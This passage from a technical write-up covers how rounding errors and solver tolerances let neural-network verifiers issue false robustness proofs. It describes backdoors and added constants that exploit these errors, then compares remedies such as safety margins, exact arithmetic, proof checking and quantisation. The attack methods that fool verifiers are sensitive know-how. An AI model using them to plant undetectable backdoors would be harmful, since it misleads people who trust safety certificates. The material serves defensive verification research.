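As a defence, Zombori and colleagues suggest changing each weight at random by up to one part in a billion, which did not affect accuracy. This disabled the backdoor about half the time. When it did not, MIPVerify found adversarial examples for 98.3% of the images. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

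A checker that uses exact arithmetic can still accept a false proof if the network itself rounds. Murray added large constants to the last hidden layer of each test network and cancelled them in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic but greatly increases rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. PGD then found counterexamples to 24 of 9,549 proofs on MNIST, 204 on Fashion-MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). PGD may have missed others, so these counts are minimums.

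Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) went further, as Murray describes, by planting backdoors that depend on the computing environment instead of the input. A change in arithmetic precision or in the order of additions triggers them. A correct proof about the ideal network may not cover such behaviour.

### Tighter constants and safety margins

The easiest remedy for big-M errors is to compute separate bounds for each unit, which also shortens the search. Another is to reduce the whole-number tolerance, to as little as 10⁻⁹, but Gurobi's *Parameter Reference* warns that this can greatly increase the running time and often has limited success. It recommends a setting that makes the solver favour solutions that still work after rounding, though this modestly slows the solver. The condition "if s = 0, then y = 0" can also be stated directly, without a large constant, but the problem then often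 takes longer to solve.

None of these remedies accounts for rounding in the network. Jia and Rinard point out that proving safety for one budget, such as 0.1, and claiming it only for a slightly smaller one, such as 0.09999, gives no guarantee either, because on some networks the rounding errors can be much larger than the margin.

A margin is reliable only if the errors provably cannot exceed it. Murray's own method computes a limit on the error that holds for every input within the budget. For example, suppose the right class leads by 1.5 points, a perturbation can reduce the lead by at most 1.2, and rounding can change it by at most 0.1 in total. The lead then stays at 0.2 or more, so the image is safe.

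This check takes milliseconds per image and loses few proofs on most of the networks Murray tested, though it loses more on CIFAR-10. It proves nothing on the networks with added constants, because the possible rounding errors are larger than the leads. FMIPVerify, which uses integer programming and also allows for the network's rounding, has results only for images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels.

### Exact arithmetic

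*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes a mode that solves integer programs without any tolerances. SCIP stores the program as exact fractions. To save time, it does much of the work in floating point, rounding each result in the direction that keeps the bounds valid, and uses exact calculations where this is not enough.

On a standard set of test problems with a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 runs and the ordinary mode solved 342. The exact mode was about ten times slower on average, partly because it lacks some of the ordinary mode's features. With those features disabled, the ordinary mode solved 235.

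The exact mode accepts only linear constraints, so it can handle L1 and L-infinity limits but not a quadratic L2 limit. For quantised inputs, it could also handle an L2 limit by using the linear form of the squared L2 norm described earlier, but this would add many constraints.

Jia and Rinard note two further requirements. The bounds on each unit must be exact, since a wrong bound can exclude a real adversarial image before the search starts. The network must also compute exactly for the result to be valid, and no deep-learning library they knew of could do this.

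### Checking the proof

Even an exact solver can contain programming errors. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, therefore had the solver record the steps of its proof in a form that a separate, much simpler program can check.

The two-pixel problem from the introduction shows how this works. The task was to minimise d1 + d2 subject to 5·d1 + 3·d2 ≥ 12, where both variables are whole numbers of zero or more. A proof that the minimum is at least 3 has three steps:

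1. Divide the constraint by 5 to get d1 + 0.6·d2 ≥ 2.4.
2. Add 0.4·d2 ≥ 0 to get d1 + d2 ≥ 2.4.
3. Round up, because d1 + d2 is a whole number, to get d1 + d2 ≥ 3.

The checker only has to multiply, add and round. For a longer search, the proof also gives a bound for each branch-and-bound case and shows that the cases cover every possibility.

SCIP 10 can write such proofs, and one of the available checkers is formally verified. Writing and checking a proof takes no longer than solving the problem. The proof does not cover presolving, the simplification of the program before the search, so a user who wants a complete proof has to check that step separately or switch it off.

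Marabou, an exact checker for neural networks, also produces proofs, which can be very long. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), if numerical errors have led to a false claim of safety, the proof check fails and the user gets a warning. Marabou's original proof checker also used floating point, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a new one with formal guarantees, described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024).

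Proof checking would expose the solver errors that Zombori and colleagues exploited, because the claim of safety was false even in exact arithmetic. It would miss the false proofs on Murray's modified networks, because those proofs were correct for the ideal network.

### What the pixel grid changes

One pixel level, about 0.0039 on the scale from 0 to 1, is nearly 4,000 times Gurobi's default constraint tolerance. If the program represents pixel values as whole numbers of levels, each value in the solution can be off by at most 0.00001 of a level, so rounding recovers the intended image. Restricting pixels to whole levels also rules out the last step of Jia and Rinard's attack, which made random changes about 20,000 times smaller than a level.

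If the weights are also whole numbers, the sums inside the network move in fixed steps. For the binarised unit in the earlier example, the constraint S ≥ 383h − 255 requires a sum of at least 128 when h = 1. If the solver accepts h = 0.99999, the requirement falls to about 127.996, which still rules out a sum of 127. The coefficient of h would have to be about 100,000, rather than 383, for the error to reach a whole step.

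Smaller steps between values leave less room for numerical error. In the two-input integer network, the rescaled sums move in steps of 1/16, or 0.0625. A big-M constant of 1,000 allows an error of 0.01, which is harmless, but a constant of 10,000 allows an error of 0.1, which is enough for the solver to accept a wrong output.

Whole numbers also remove rounding from the network's own additions. A 32-bit floating-point number can store every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly, and a first-layer sum over 784 pixels with weights of ±1 is at most 199,920, so the order of the additions makes no difference. This holds only if the network computes with the pixel levels themselves. If it first divides each pixel by 255, a sum that should be exactly zero may come out slightly negative and switch a unit off.

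In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas base their integer program on the quantised network's exact integer operations. For hardware that computes in floating point, Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, chosen large enough that rounding each result to the nearest allowed value removes any floating-point error.

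Restricting images to a grid does not restrict the scores to one when the network has ordinary floating-point weights. Two classes can therefore score within a billionth of a point of each other on an 8-bit image, and rounding can then decide the label. All of Murray's false proofs on the modified networks involved pairs of 8-bit images, and the backdoor of Zombori and colleagues needs a change of only 13 whole levels.

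Lower precision increases the risk even without an attacker. When Murray ran the ordinarily trained networks in 16-bit floating point, the budgets at which false proofs occurred rose to between about 0.0004 and 0.009. That search was not restricted to the grid, but the top of that range exceeds two pixel levels.
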